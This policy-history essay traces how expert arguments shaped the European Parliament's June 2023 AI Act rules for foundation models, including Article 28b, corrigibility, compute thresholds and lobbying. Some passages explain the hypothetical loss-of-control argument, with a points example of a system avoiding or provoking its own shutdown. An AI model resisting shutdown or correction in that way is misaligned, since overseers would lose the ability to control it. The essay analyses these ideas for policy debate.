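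The argument starts from the unpredictable abilities that the pause letter described. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, and find out afterwards what it can do. Testers find the abilities they think to look for, so some dangerous ones may stay hidden until after release.

If a company trains a capable system to pursue an objective that differs a little from what people want, the system may pursue it in ways nobody intended. The system also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would prevent it from reaching the objective. This is true even if nobody gave it a desire to survive and it feels no ill will. The problem hardly matters with a weak system, because its owners can correct it. But if the system plans better than its owners, they may not be able to correct it, and they would not get a second attempt.

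If that is right, a regulator cannot wait for the first accidents, as it can with a faulty toaster. The remedy is to check models before release or during training, as the pause letter proposed. Someone other than the developer should do the checking, since a company in a race has a strong reason to believe that its model is safe.

In spring 2023 the evidence was much better for the first part of this argument than for the second. Models such as GPT-3 had already surprised their makers. The claim that a system might resist correction, which GPT-4 was not capable of doing, rested mostly on reasoning about future systems. The first part alone was enough to cause problems for a law organised by intended use, and an MEP could accept it without accepting the second.

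Helberger and Diakopoulos wrote in February that it was "simply impossible to predict" what risks very powerful models would bring. They did not mention a loss of control. Their examples were factual errors, people relying on ChatGPT for legal advice, disinformation, cybersecurity, and regulators who could not keep up with the number of cases. The Parliament's draft of that month treated content that falsely appears authentic as the main danger of text generators. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought this was a guess, and that legislators should not write guesses into an annex that is hard to change.

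Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a separate "general-risk" category for these systems, with duties suited to them. One duty would concern what they called extraction fairness, the question of whether developers may take enormous amounts of other people's writing (300 billion words for ChatGPT, by their figure) without permission or payment. They also suggested a duty for "very large generative AI models" comparable to Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That article requires very large platforms and search engines to look regularly for systemic risks to fundamental rights and society.

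This proposal for systemic-risk duties on the largest models came ten months before the EU's negotiators agreed on such duties, and it was not based on extinction risk. It borrowed its idea from the Digital Services Act, which classes a platform as "very large" by its number of users. By that measure, a powerful model that a company has just trained and nobody uses yet poses no systemic risk. This was acceptable to Helberger and Diakopoulos, who worried about the effects of mass use, but it would have missed the stage that mattered most to Russell and Tegmark.

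FLI wanted much less from the AI Act than its letter had called for. After the committees voted in May, Jones (2023) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that FLI was "delighted" that the draft included general-purpose systems, in line with its 2021 position paper, though the draft contained no moratorium. In July the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked for "tweaks" so that the law would also cover systems that can act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or plan over longer periods. That request is much closer to the argument about control than anything Tegmark reportedly said at the hearing, but FLI made it after the Parliament had voted.

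Russell told MEPs in Brussels that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* by the campaign group PauseAI. The meeting took place well after the events of 2023.

### The same clause for different reasons

People worried about AI's present harms and people worried about losing control of it were often rude about each other, but their demands overlapped. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* agreed with the pause letter on "provenance and watermarking systems" that help people tell real media from synthetic, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021. Both groups also rejected exemptions for developers who disclaim responsibility. They shared some distrust of the companies, and FLI wrote that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated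 to unelected tech leaders".

Independent evaluation before release is the clearest example of a measure that experts supported for different reasons. Kak and colleagues wanted it because a company has little reason to look for racist output or leaked medical records in its own product. Russell and Tegmark wanted it because nobody, including the company, knows what a new model can do. An MEP did not have to choose between these reasons to support a clause requiring outside experts to test models.

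The disagreement returns over which models the clause covers and what the experts test for. One side wanted a very wide category that included welfare software, while FLI cared most about a handful of systems at the frontier. Measuring whether a model describes Muslims as violent requires different skills and access from checking whether it can help design a nerve agent. A short clause can require both kinds of test, but a company that has to comply cheaply will do whichever is easier.

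The experts divide similarly over transparency about training data. It was central for Kak and colleagues because they saw much of the harm as being in the data. For the argument about control, it is useful but secondary, because a complete description of the training data would not show what the model had learned from it.

### Regulate the use

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, thought most of these proposals put the duties in the wrong place. He had argued this since February in a paper on ChatGPT-type models with Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, and he repeated much of the argument in written testimony for a public hearing of the German Bundestag on 24 May (Hacker (2023), in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*).

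Hacker's main objection is practical. Under the Council's text, the maker of a model like the one behind ChatGPT would have to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in every possible high-risk use, including recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. It would then have to plan measures against risks that depend on products nobody has built, many of which would never exist. Hacker thought this would cost a great deal and produce "much ado about nothing".

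He compares models to screws, which have to meet very strict standards if they are made for a spacecraft but not if they are sold in a DIY shop. He argues that the full high-risk rules should likewise apply to a language model only when someone uses it for a high-risk purpose.

Hacker also worried that only large companies would be left in the market. OpenAI or Google could pay for hundreds of hypothetical risk assessments, but an open-source project could not. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, came out of research at LMU Munich, and the Act's exemption for research would probably have ended once the developers released the model to the public. Strict duties on every developer could therefore strengthen the few large companies that Kak and colleagues wanted to restrain.

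Microsoft's version of this argument, that the law should regulate applications and leave the technology alone, implies no duties on models at all. Hacker did not go that far. He wanted all developers to meet minimum standards:

- selected rules on training data, particularly against discrimination
- cybersecurity
- reports on where the data came from, how the model performs and what has gone wrong
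- attention to energy use and emissions
- content moderation on the pattern of the Digital Services Act

For moderation, users and registered "trusted flaggers" would send the developer any prompt that produced harmful output, and the developer's engineers would have to respond and block it. But he rejected general risk assessment at the level of the model. When the Parliament's committees adopted such a duty for foundation models in May, he told the Bundestag that it was "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se".

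Hacker largely accepts the value-chain argument on data, where it is strongest. The screw is a poor comparison here, and his own list reflects this, because a spacecraft company can test a screw before using it, while a company that rents a language model cannot test the data behind it.

Hacker's answer to unpredictable capabilities is weaker. He would block harmful outputs after someone reports them, which is reasonable for hate speech, where the damage grows with repetition, but not for instructions for a chemical weapon. This approach also fails if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, as with Stable Diffusion, because the developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers. Hacker calls malicious users arguably a greater danger than the model itself, but he has mass-produced fake news and hate speech in mind.

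The Bundestag's committee asked him whether generative AI needed a systemic risk analysis like the one in the Digital Services Act. He agreed that society should carry out such an analysis, including of malicious use and long-term effects on jobs. But he thought developers were badly placed to do it, and proposed giving the work to the new AI office, national regulators or NGOs. His view has some merit, since OpenAI knows no more than anyone else about the future of employment. However, outsiders cannot study a model without access to it, so his proposal would still need to require developers to provide that access.

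### When and how the advice arrived

Hacker spoke at a formal hearing, but before another parliament and after the committees in Brussels had voted. Russell and Bengio also testified after that vote, at a US Senate hearing on 25 July (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The table lists the experts' statements alongside the state of the Parliament's text.

| Date | Statement | Channel | The Parliament's text at the time |
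|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2022 | Muller, Tegmark, Renda, Russell | Public hearing of IMCO and LIBE | A month before the rapporteurs' draft report |
| 16 February 2023 | Helberger and Diakopoulos | Journal essay | Shortly after first reports of a plan to make text generators high-risk |
| 22 March | FLI's pause letter | Open letter to AI labs | Eight days after the first proposal on general-purpose AI |
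| 31 March | Muller | Policy brief | Talks on that proposal under way |
| 31 March | *Stochastic Parrots* authors | Public statement | Talks on that proposal under way |
| 13 April | Kak and colleagues | Policy brief with signatories | A week before the stricter rules for foundation models |
| 24 May | Hacker | Public hearing of the Bundestag | 13 days after the committee vote |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | One-sentence public statement | 19 days after the committee vote |
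| 25 July | Russell and Bengio | US Senate hearing | Six weeks after the full Parliament's vote |

The rapporteurs' proposal of 14 March already contained outside audits and checks for biased data. By then, MEPs had been exposed to the value-chain argument longer than to the other three, through the hearing and FLI's written submissions since 2021. The brief by Kak and colleagues came later but was well timed, six days before the political meeting on general-purpose AI, and it discussed the Act's articles directly. Kak and colleagues did not get everything they asked for, because they had wanted one wide category and the negotiators then singled out foundation models for stricter treatment.

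It is harder to tell what companies argued in their private meetings with MEPs in March. Lobby registers list meetings but seldom record what anyone said, so MEPs may have heard the case for regulating only the uses of AI more than the published record suggests.

The best-known warning of the year came too late for the committees to consider. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had told the EU in 2022 to regulate applications.

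IMCO and LIBE had voted on 11 May, so the statement cannot have shaped the text they agreed. The full Parliament did not vote until 14 June, and some members must have read about the statement by then. But it would have been hard to turn into an amendment even if it had come earlier, because it named no law, duty or type of model. It was deliberately general, which allowed people who disagreed about most other things to sign it.

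Benifei, at least, was not persuaded. Three weeks after the Parliament's vote, he told Fortune, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios" (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*).

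## What the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023

IMCO and LIBE approved their joint report on 11 May. Agence Europe reported that The Left was the only group that did not support it in the final vote, and that Identity and Democracy and the ECR were divided. The report already had the definition of a foundation model that the full Parliament adopted a month later. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023), by lawyers at Covington for Inside Privacy, quotes that definition. Providers of foundation models that broke the rules would face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher (Digital Watch, *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote*, 2023), a maximum of about $4 billion for Microsoft.

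### The debate and the vote

The full Parliament debated the report in Strasbourg on 13 June, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to the official record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), Benifei began by telling members that warnings about sentient algorithms wiping out humanity often came from the technology companies that feared what they had created. He said Europe had meanwhile been working on an answer to existing risks, not future ones. For systems like ChatGPT, he wanted transparency, less discrimination and less illegal content.

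Tudorache admitted that generative AI based on powerful foundation models had taken him "by surprise and by storm". He summed up the new rules as requiring diligence over what the models generate and openness about copyrighted training material, and he did not mention a loss of control.

Many of the other speakers argued about facial recognition. The centre-right EPP had tabled amendments to let the police use it live in public places to look for missing children or prevent terrorist attacks, and several members accused the EPP of going back on the committees' deal. Foundation models were much less controversial, and only a few members mentioned extreme risks, all briefly.

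Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that half of all AI researchers had put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10%, and asked who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. Her figure came from a 2022 survey and describes only the researchers who answered it. She credited the Parliament's rules for large generative models with making them safe to use, but the danger she then described was disinformation. Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish member of the ECR, repeated the pause letter's warning about losing control of civilisation, then praised the bans on social scoring and subliminal manipulation, which would do nothing to prevent that loss of control. Francesca Donato, an Italian independent, thought there was still some doubt about AI developing out of control and hoped that other advanced countries would regulate it too.

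Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, cited Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat, but concluded that the law should focus on "the intended use of the technology and not on the technology itself". Applying that principle consistently would have meant removing Article 28b, the new article on foundation models, because it applies regardless of intended use. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, was also inconsistent. She congratulated the Parliament on its approach to general-purpose AI, then said a minute later that "the focus on the use of technology" was the future-proof approach.

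Svenja Hahn said that in the political compromise, negotiators had chosen quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI instead of bans or a high-risk classification. In a written statement, Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian Christian Democrat, called the result an intermediate category with extra transparency duties. Nobody seems to have expected a moratorium any more. Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP told members there would be no pauses, and Thierry Breton, the single market commissioner, also rejected a moratorium.

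On 14 June the Parliament adopted the report by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Agence Europe). Just before the vote, Tudorache told members that 300 media outlets had covered the committee vote and that 99.6% of the reports were positive. Afterwards he asked the Parliament to send the file to negotiations with the Council, adding, "In fact, we start tonight" (European Parliament, *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens*, 2023).

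### Which models the text covers

Article 3 of the adopted text keeps almost word for word the March definition that Meyer had quoted, but applies it to foundation models instead of general-purpose AI systems. The adopted version contains the clumsy phrase "AI system model", which looks like a half-finished correction.

The Parliament separately defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people can adapt to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". Under Recital 60e, a foundation model can be implemented in a general-purpose system, as GPT-4 is in ChatGPT, or in a system with a single purpose, such as a CV sorter. One foundation model can therefore be used in "countless" other products.

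The definition of a foundation model sets no minimum for size, abilities or number of users. It requires training on broad data "at scale" but gives no figure, so a fairly modest language model from a university could have qualified alongside GPT-4. Recital 60g excludes models built for a narrower set of applications that cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks, on the grounds that they are easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. That reasoning is doubtful, because a narrow neural network that recognises tumours can be as hard to understand as a chatbot.

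This exclusion also matters for catastrophic risk. FLI supported a pause by citing a drug-design model that could generate chemical weapons, but that model was probably too specialised to count as a foundation model. MEPs whose main aim was to prevent mass casualties would have had a reason to include it.

### Who owes what along the value chain

Suppose again that a small firm builds a CV sorter on OpenAI's model. The firm would still be the provider of a high-risk system, but Article 28 would require OpenAI to give the firm technical documentation, information about the model's capabilities, and technical access or other help, as far as the firm needed these to comply. The Council's position also required such cooperation.

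The adopted text was more lenient than the March draft towards companies that substantially modified someone else's general-purpose system. Such a company would become the provider of a high-risk system only if its modification made the system high-risk. A publisher that adapted a chatbot to answer questions about its cookbooks, for example, would not become one under this rule.

Recital 60f covers models that customers use through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Under the recital, the developer should keep cooperating with customers for as long as it provides the service, unless it hands over the model with extensive information about the data and development process, or restricts the service so that customers can comply without its help. Kak and colleagues had made the same point in April.

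Under Article 28a, an unfair term in a contract for components of a high-risk system would not bind a start-up or other small company if a larger supplier had imposed the term and refused to negotiate. A term would be unfair if, for example, it excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence. The supplier would have to prove that it had not imposed the term. Helberger and Diakopoulos had asked regulators to check the terms that model developers set for their customers, and Article 28a partly meets that request. Their request may not have been the source, though, because the EU was already planning similar protection for small firms in its Data Act.

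### What Article 28b requires

A provider must meet the requirements of Article 28b before it puts a foundation model on the market. This applies whether the provider sells the model alone, builds it into a product, offers it as a service or gives it away under an open-source licence. Unlike the Council, the Parliament made no exception for small companies or for providers that rule out high-risk uses in their instructions.

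The first duty is to identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" to the environment, to democracy and the rule of law, and to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must do this before and throughout development, using suitable methods such as involving independent experts, and must document any risks it cannot mitigate.

"Reasonably foreseeable" is an awkward test for a technology whose makers often discover its abilities after training. OpenAI could hardly have listed a risk from an ability that nobody expected GPT-4 to have. The text also supports a stricter reading. A regulator might argue that providers should by now expect models to have surprising abilities, and should therefore test for dangerous ones even without a particular reason to expect them.

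It is also unclear what happens if the remaining risks are serious. Article 28b requires the provider to document them, but not to withhold the model. The Parliament was stricter with users of high-risk systems. Under Article 29a, a town council that wants to use such a system must first assess its effect on fundamental rights, and must not use it if it cannot identify a detailed plan to mitigate the harm. For a foundation model, a regulator would have had to argue that the model failed the separate requirement of an "appropriate" level of safety.

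A foundation model provider may use only datasets subject to appropriate data governance, which includes examining the sources for suitability and bias. For a company that has scraped billions of web pages, this could mean a serious audit or a few automatic filters, depending on how much a regulator expects.

Next comes the requirement on how the model itself must perform, which a later part of this section takes up. The other general duties are more administrative:

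- use applicable standards to reduce energy use and waste, and build the model so that its consumption can be measured and logged
- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation for ten years
- set up a quality management system, "with the possibility to experiment" in doing so
- register the model in a public EU database

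The energy duty would not apply until the relevant standards were published. Kim van Sparrentak said in the debate that the Greens had wanted to make these standards compulsory.

In meeting all these duties, providers had to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, including the latest methods of measurement. The Parliament named no tests, leaving them to standards bodies and to the EU authorities that were to develop benchmarks under Article 58a. This avoided the tick-box exercise that Kak and colleagues had feared, but in June 2023 a provider could not tell from the article how much testing was enough.

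These obligations would not have applied to a developer that trained a model but never released it. Article 2 kept the February draft's exemption for work done before a product reaches the market, provided that the work respects fundamental rights and existing law. The references to risk reduction "throughout development" therefore take effect only when the company wants to sell the model or put it into service, and it must then be able to show what it did during training. This is too late if the main danger is that a company loses control of a system inside its own laboratory, as some of the pause letter's supporters feared.

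### Extra duties for generative models

Article 28b imposes three further duties on foundation models used in systems that generate content such as "complex text, images, audio, or video". The phrase "complex text" remained from the February draft, which had classed text generators as high-risk, but its consequences in the June text were much lighter.

First, providers must comply with the Act's existing transparency rule, so that people know they are dealing with an AI system. In the debate, Benifei said he wanted to spell out watermarking more clearly in the negotiations with the Council.

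The second duty is to train the model with adequate safeguards against generating content that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression. This came from the last-minute change that Euractiv reported in April. The provider has to meet the state of the art in preventing content such as illegal hate speech, which at the time meant techniques such as filtering the data and training the model to refuse. It does not have to guarantee that no user will ever produce such content.

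Third, a provider must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of its use of training data protected by copyright. The provider does not have to pay or ask permission under this duty, and the text leaves existing copyright law as it was. The duty is harder to comply with than it looks, because copyright protects most text automatically, including blog posts and restaurant reviews, and there is no complete register of who owns what. A list of every protected work would be enormous, while a sentence such as "we used public websites" would not help an author find out whether a company had used her novel. "Sufficiently detailed" must mean something between the two, but the Parliament did not specify how much detail is enough.

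### Predictability, interpretability and corrigibility

Providers must design a foundation model to achieve appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. They must assess these qualities through methods such as evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing. Performance, safety and cybersecurity are familiar from product law, but the other three terms come from AI research.

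Predictability concerns how well developers can tell in advance what a model will do when it receives an unfamiliar request or is trained further. Interpretability concerns how well they can explain why the model behaves as it does. A developer may know from tests that a model usually refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but not know what inside the model produces the refusal. It is then hard to say whether the model will still refuse when someone phrases the question differently.

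In ordinary English, something is corrigible if people can correct it. AI safety researchers use the word more narrowly, for a system that lets its operators change its goals, retrain it or switch it off, without resisting or deceiving them. They think this is difficult because of the argument about control that Russell and Tegmark made.

Suppose a system earns 100 points for completing its task and 0 if its operators switch it off first. If it is good enough at planning, its best plan is one in which nobody reaches the switch. If the operators also award 100 points for being switched off, the system has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working or to warn anyone that it is broken. If they award 110 points, the system does best by provoking them into switching it off. Adjusting the score replaces one problem with another, and in 2023 nobody had a general method for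 building a corrigible system.

The Parliament did not define "corrigibility". If it meant the term as researchers use it, it was asking companies for something that researchers did not know how to guarantee, in order to prevent behaviour that no model then on sale was seriously capable of. The everyday meaning is easier to apply. If the CV firm discovers that the model leaks telephone numbers, the developer should be able to correct the fault after release. The words "throughout its lifecycle" fit this reading well, though open-source developers could not correct copies already downloaded.

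The origin of the word "corrigibility" is also uncertain. Meyer's summary of the March draft does not mention it, so a negotiator probably added it in the following weeks, when the pause letter and the replies to it were getting wide news coverage. The word is unusual in a law, so it most likely came from someone who knew the research. But it is only one word in a list of six, and none of the speakers on 13 June is on record as explaining it.

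What the first three duties of Article 28b require depends largely on the meaning of "appropriate", which appears in them six times. A company could argue that its model is appropriately interpretable because it is as interpretable as any other large model. A regulator could answer that if nobody understands such models, none of them is interpretable enough for wide release. The reference to the state of the art favours the company's reading.

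### Not high-risk, and not ready for audits

Recital 60g states that these duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Hacker had told the Bundestag in May that they did, and he was right about the risk assessment. But a provider of a high-risk system has more duties than a provider of a foundation model. For example, it must complete a formal conformity assessment, put the CE mark on its product, and monitor the product after the sale. If the system is involved in a serious incident that breaches fundamental rights law, the provider must report it within 72 hours. Article 28b contains none of these requirements, so it would not have obliged a company to report a serious accident involving its foundation model.

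The Parliament deliberately omitted compulsory audits. In recital 60h, it wrote that expertise in assessing foundation models was "lacking" and that "third-party auditing methods are still under development". It noted that the industry was therefore developing its own methods that partly served the purpose of an audit, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The recital then describes "internal assessments", with independent evaluators as one possible measure.

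Article 28b is consistent with this, since it mentions independent experts only after the words "such as". A provider could have argued that it was free to choose another suitable method. If Meyer's summary of the March draft is accurate, the duty to submit to external audits weakened considerably in three months, while many of the public appeals were for stricter rules.

Kak and colleagues had also thought the methods were immature, but they did not want the industry to fill the gap. The Parliament was right that there were few qualified auditors in June 2023, but a compulsory audit, perhaps starting two years later, would have given people a reason to become auditors. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the negotiators that autumn to require third-party assessment before release.

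### The AI Office and "large training runs"

The Parliament wanted to create an AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality and a management board of national regulators, unlike the current AI Office, which is part of the Commission. National authorities would have enforced the Act, and the office would have advised and coordinated them.

Article 56b would have tasked the AI Office with monitoring foundation models and holding regular talks with their developers about compliance and "industry best practices for self-governance". National regulators could attend these talks. The office would also have issued opinions on trends, including "emerging systemic threats relating to artificial intelligence". That phrase is the closest the provisions on foundation models and the AI Office come to the later term "systemic risk". The Parliament did not use the word "systemic"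 in Article 28b or recitals 60e to 60h, nor did it single out any group of foundation models there as more dangerous than the rest.

But one of the office's tasks, in point (r), concerns the most powerful models. The office would issue and update guidelines on the thresholds above which training a foundation model counts as a "large training run". Article 3 defines this as the production of "a powerful AI model" that needs computing resources above "a very high threshold". The office would also record and monitor known large training runs. Each year it would report on the "development, proliferation, and use" of foundation models and suggest policies.

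The Parliament's text therefore contained the idea of sorting models by training compute six months before the negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations. But the text gives no number, and a developer that crossed the threshold would have had the same legal duties as the maker of a smaller foundation model. The developer would not even have had to report the training run, because the office was to monitor only "known instances". The office might have learned of an undisclosed run from the press. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to close this gap by requiring developers to notify regulators when they began large-scale training and to disclose how much computing power they used.

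### Which argument each clause answers

Dates and wording suggest where the clauses came from but cannot prove influence. The table lists the earliest dated trace of each main provision and the expert argument that fits it best. "By 14 June" means the provision is in the adopted text but not in Meyer's summary of the March draft.

| Provision | Earliest dated trace | Argument that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
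| Documentation for downstream firms | French Presidency draft, May 2022 | Only the developer can fix the model |
| Data governance | French Presidency draft, May 2022 | Only the developer can fix the model; existing harms |
| Registration in an EU database | FLI's draft articles, May 2022 | Only the developer can fix the model |
| Outside evaluation | FLI's draft articles, May 2022 | Existing harms; unpredictable capabilities |
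| Record of risks that remain | 14 March (Meyer) | Unpredictable capabilities; duties to customers |
| Predictability and interpretability | 14 March (Meyer) | Unpredictable capabilities |
| Copyright summary | 17 April | Fairness to the people whose work developers use |
| Safeguards against illegal content | Late April (Euractiv) | Existing harms |
| Corrigibility | By 14 June | Loss of control, or repair after release |
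| Energy standards | By 14 June | Environmental policy |
| Thresholds for large training runs | By 14 June | Unpredictable capabilities; loss of control |

The value-chain argument is the best-supported explanation for the Parliament's rules on foundation models, because the Parliament gave it as a reason. According to recital 60g, foundation models need specific rules because of their complexity and "unexpected impact", and because of the downstream provider's "lack of control over the foundation model's development and the consequent power imbalance". The aim is "a fair sharing of responsibilities". ALLAI and FLI had made much the same argument since 2022. The phrase "unexpected impact" is closer to what Helberger and Diakopoulos wrote about risks that nobody can predict, but most of the sentence is about the relationship between companies.

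The negotiators' accounts also suggest that fear of catastrophe was not a main reason for Article 28b. Advisers such as Laura Caroli, whom IAPP describes as Benifei's lead technical negotiator, worked on the details, and MEPs explained the purpose in the chamber. Deirdre Clune, a shadow rapporteur for the EPP, said that developers of large models should tell providers how they had trained them. Benifei spoke of discrimination and illegal content, and Tudorache spoke of the millions of smaller companies and start-ups that might use the models. These speeches were meant to win votes, so they may not reveal everything the negotiators had discussed in private. But they came two weeks after the extinction statement, and the speakers would probably have mentioned catastrophe if it had been a main concern.

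Even if every MEP had been certain that AI would never escape human control or help anyone to kill on a large scale, they would still have had good reasons for the rules on data, documentation, copyright and illegal content. They would also have wanted providers to look for risks to health and safety, since a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice. Predictability would still have mattered, because an unpredictable model causes problems for any company that builds a product on it. Corrigibility would also have been worth having, in the everyday sense that a model's faults can be corrected.

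The provision on large training runs is the hardest to explain in this way. A model does not need much computing power to discriminate against job applicants, and Kak and colleagues had warned against concentrating on the most advanced systems. Energy use could be a reason to track large runs, but Article 28b already covers energy separately. The provision makes most sense if the MEPs thought that more computing power could produce abilities nobody had planned. That was the reasoning behind the pause letter and FLI's idea of a compute threshold for the pause. In April the negotiators had repeatedly written of "very powerful" AI in their call to action.

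Even here the MEPs may have had less dramatic motives, such as wanting to know how far Europe was behind the United States, since the office was to report on opportunities as well as risks. This provision gave a task to a public body and imposed no duty on any company. In its July recommendations for the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute praised the Parliament's text on different grounds, welcoming the clear allocation of responsibility along the value chain and the information that small European firms would get about the models in their products.

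## Objections to the Parliament's text and proposals for tiers, June to early November 2023

Article 28b gave OpenAI the same duties as volunteers who train a language model and give it away. Large European companies thought these duties were too heavy for any developer. Open-source developers thought volunteers could not meet some of them, and several research groups wanted stricter rules for only a few powerful models. By early November, the Parliament had abandoned the idea of a single set of rules for all developers.

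### How far developers already met the draft

The day after the Parliament's vote, four researchers at Stanford University published a comparison of the text with what developers were actually doing. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, counted 22 requirements for foundation model providers. They scored ten providers on the 12 requirements that outsiders could judge from public information:

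- **Data:** sources, governance and use of copyrighted material
- **Computing:** the amount used in training, and the energy consumed
- **Model:** capabilities and limits, risks and their mitigation, benchmark results, and testing
- **Deployment:** labels on machine-generated content, the EU countries where the model is available, and documentation for downstream firms

Each requirement was worth up to four points, so a perfect score was 48. The two lead authors each graded every provider separately before the whole team settled the final scores. Their grades agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

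No provider came close to the maximum of 48 points. Tech Brew (2023) lists 36 points for BLOOM, an open model from the research collaboration BigScience, 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Israel's AI21 Labs, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each got less than a quarter of the points.

The providers did worst on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and evaluation. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data. Many listed their models' risks, but few described what they had done to reduce those risks or how well it had worked. The draft required providers to explain why any remaining risks could not be reduced, and none did. "We cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are," Klyman said in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

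Developers of open models did well on data and computing, where EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, scored 19 out of 20. Companies that kept their models on their own servers did better on deployment, where Google's PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible because taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives 42 points. This argument is convincing for OpenAI, which could have published much of what it kept secret, including GPT-4's training compute. It is less convincing for BigScience, which cannot control how people use a model they have already downloaded.

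The scores also understate how hard it would have been to comply with the full text, because the researchers had to leave out some of the most demanding requirements. The scores measure disclosure more than safety, so Claude's low score does not mean it was more dangerous than BLOOM.

The study contained an early proposal for an upper tier. Bommasani and colleagues wanted providers to disclose how people use their models, for example for medical or legal advice. To avoid overburdening small companies, they suggested limiting this duty to the most influential providers, as the Digital Services Act does with very large platforms. In the following months the team "extensively engaged with EU legislators", according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

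### The executives' letter

On 30 June more than 150 executives signed a letter asking the EU to revise the text (Fortune, 2023). They included the heads of Siemens and Renault, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the three founders of Mistral AI, a new Paris start-up that had not yet released a model. Cédric O, France's former digital minister, also signed, as did Philipp Hacker, who had made a more careful case to the Bundestag in May for regulating uses.

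The executives objected in their open letter that the Parliament's text would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They expected innovative companies to leave, investors to withdraw their money and Europe to fall behind the United States in productivity. They also saw a cultural danger, because language models might replace search engines and become everyday assistants.

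They supported some rules, writing that developers should have to take care in building models, label AI-generated content in a standard way and test new models before release. But they wanted the law to state only broad principles, with a body of experts to apply and update them, because "we know very little about the real risks".

In February, Helberger and Diakopoulos had also based their argument on how little was known about the risks, but they concluded that developers should keep looking for them. The executives' complaint about a "rigid compliance logic" is also odd, since Article 28b mostly required whatever was "appropriate" and left the details to standards bodies. Their worry about cost is easier to accept, because a vague duty can be expensive, particularly for a small company whose lawyers have to guess what a regulator will want.

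FLI answered the competitiveness argument in July. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wrote that computing power, data and talent would decide the future of European AI, not regulation. They said that London had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined, and that OpenAI alone had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the whole United Kingdom. They added that under heavy regulation, the fatality risk of flying fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year.

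These figures show that Europe was behind before it had an AI Act, but the Act could still widen the gap, since an investor choosing between Paris and San Francisco might see the law as a reason to avoid Paris. The comparison with aviation is also weak, because a software company can often choose where to launch first, whereas passengers cannot choose an unregulated airline.

Brakel and Uuk wanted stricter rules than the Parliament's. They repeated FLI's demand for outside assessment of general-purpose systems and added "know your customer" checks, in which a developer finds out how its business customers use the model and ends their access if necessary.

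They also opposed sorting general-purpose systems into classes with different duties. They argued that a developer might stop small European firms from building on its model just to stay in the class with lighter duties. They thought Claude already fell outside the Parliament's definition of a foundation model, because Anthropic sold it only as a stand-alone product. This seems wrong, since the definition depends on whether people *can* adapt a model, and the Stanford team had scored Claude without hesitation. But their point about incentives applies to any system of tiers, because developers will have a reason to stay in a tier with lighter duties.

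### What OpenAI had asked for

Ten days before the executives' letter, *Time* published documents about OpenAI's lobbying that it had obtained from the Commission under freedom of information rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," and described the precautions it already took against misuse.

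OpenAI objected in particular to an early version of the text-generator entry, which also covered images and was circulating five months before the February 2023 draft. OpenAI thought labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It also asked to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and wanted the law to treat drafting job descriptions or exam questions as low-risk.

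The text the Parliament adopted did not contain the entry. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of EDRi. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

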